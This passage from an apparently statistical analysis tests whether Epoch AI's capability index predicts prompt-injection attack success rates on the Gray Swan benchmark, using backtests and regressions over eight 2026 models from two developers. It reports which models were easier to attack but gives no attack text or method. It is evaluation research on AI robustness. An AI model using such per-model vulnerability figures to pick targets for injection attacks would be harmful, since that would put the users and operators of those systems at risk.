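Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 has prompt-injection results for eight models from two developers, enough for a small test. The metric is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds on the Gray Swan benchmark, and the index is the public ECI from Epoch AI's September table. A higher index should go with a lower chance of a successful attack. The test uses the criterion from the start of this section.

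| Model | Release (2026) | ECI | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | 20.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 5.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 2.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 155.9 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July | 158.9 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July | 156.2 | 43.9% |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 2.0% |

The data fall short of the procedure in three ways. The results were public before anyone chose the criterion, so this is a weaker test than one planned in advance. The index values date from after all eight releases. The value for Mythos 5 is that of Fable 5, its general-access version. However, no rate is at 0% or 100%, and the ECI consists of capability benchmarks, so its inputs should not include a rate of successful attacks.

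Across all eight models, the ECI and the logit of the attack success rate correlate at only −0.48, because OpenAI's models were much easier to attack than Anthropic's at the same index value. Within developers, the correlation is −0.89. Each additional ECI point is associated with a 0.19 drop in the logit, or about 17% lower odds of a successful attack.

Comparing each model with the same developer's previous release (GPT-5.5 for all three versions of GPT-5.6) gives six changes. In five, the attack rate moved in the opposite direction to the index, as expected. The exception is Terra, whose index value is almost the same as GPT-5.5's. Adding release date to the regression leaves the slope at −0.19. The relationship is therefore negative in all three versions of the data.

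In the backtest, the index forecast starts from the logit of the developer's last result and adds the shared slope multiplied by the change in the index. The slope is estimated only from models released earlier, and the new model's index value is treated as known. For Opus 5, the last result is Sonnet 5's 5.9%, a logit of −2.77. The index rose by 5.72 points and the slope at that time was −0.169, so the forecast logit is −2.77 − 0.97 = −3.74, or 2.3%. The date forecast works the same way, with days instead of index points.

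| Model | Measured | Index | No change | Own trend | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 26.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| Root mean square error (logits) | | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.20 |

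OpenAI had only one earlier result, so extending its own trend gives the same forecast as assuming no change. The index has the lowest error overall, and it still does if any one forecast is left out. That includes the forecast for Sonnet 5, where the two date-based methods did very badly because they extended a line through two releases only twelve days apart. On OpenAI's three models alone, release date predicted slightly better than the index, but it gave all three the same forecast because they came out on the same day.

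A forecaster can estimate the slope from one developer's models and test it on another's. When the slope comes from Anthropic's models and the forecast starts from GPT-5.5, the index predicts the three GPT-5.6 models with an error of 0.54, compared with 0.70 for assuming no change and 1.49 for using the date. When the slope comes from OpenAI's models and the forecast starts from Opus 4.8, the index's error for the other three Anthropic models is 0.29, compared with 0.76 and 0.97. The index has the lowest error in both tests, although the margin is modest for OpenAI's models.

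Only the slope carries over from one developer to the other. Without a starting point from OpenAI, Anthropic's line predicts an attack rate of 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a seventh of the measured rate. If OpenAI's public services have extra safeguards, the gap between the models themselves is even larger.

The slopes are −0.17 for Anthropic and −0.23 for OpenAI. The difference of 0.07 is smaller than its standard error of 0.09, so partial pooling would move both towards the shared slope. The placebo test shuffles the index values within each developer, which can be done in 576 ways. Of these, 17 (3%) give a slope at least as steep as the real one in either direction.

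By the criterion, the index is useful, but only for estimating this attack rate for a released model that has a known index value and whose developer has another model with a measured attack rate. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro has an ECI of 161.7. Starting from GPT-5.5's attack rate and using the shared slope gives an estimate of about 13% for GPT-5.5 Pro, with a range of 9% to 19% for one typical error either side.

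Whether the index will track the metric in the next generation of models is "undecidable". Much of the evidence comes from comparing large and small models that a developer released within weeks of each other. The smaller models scored lower on the index and were easier to attack. Only two comparisons are between successive flagship models. The index predicted the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 fairly well. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that the attack success rate would fall to about 14%, but the rate hardly changed.

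The result also doesn't extend to other kinds of attack. Sonnet 5 has the lowest index value of the four Anthropic models, but it was the hardest of them to attack in coding and browsing. A forecaster who had tested the index against coding and browsing attacks first would probably have rejected it. The ECI's error bars are another weakness, because they extend about three points either way for the strongest models, while all eight models lie within seven points of each other.

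### When to repeat the test

A verdict describes the conditions under which developers built and tested the models in the data. The forecaster should run the test again after any of these changes:

- **A new training method.** Reasoning models changed the pace of the ECI, and they may also have changed its relationship with skills such as agentic coding.
- **A targeted safety intervention.** Training against a particular failure, or adding a filter that blocks it, can change the metric without affecting the index.
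- **A revised evaluation.** New tasks, attackers, graders or scaffolds can move the metric even when the models stay the same. The evaluator should run some older models on the new version so that the forecaster can link the two.
- **A revised index.** According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), seven newly tracked benchmarks became inputs to the ECI in July 2026. Epoch AI may also change the two models that fix the scale. A simple change of units requires only a new slope, but new benchmarks can change the ranking and spacing of models.
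- **A metric near its floor or ceiling.** Once most new models score close to 0% or 100%, further gains in the index can't show up in the metric.
- **A run of errors in the same direction.** Three forecasts in a row that are all too high or all too low will occur by chance a quarter of the time. For five in a row the figure is about 6%, which is low enough to justify checking for a change that nobody announced.
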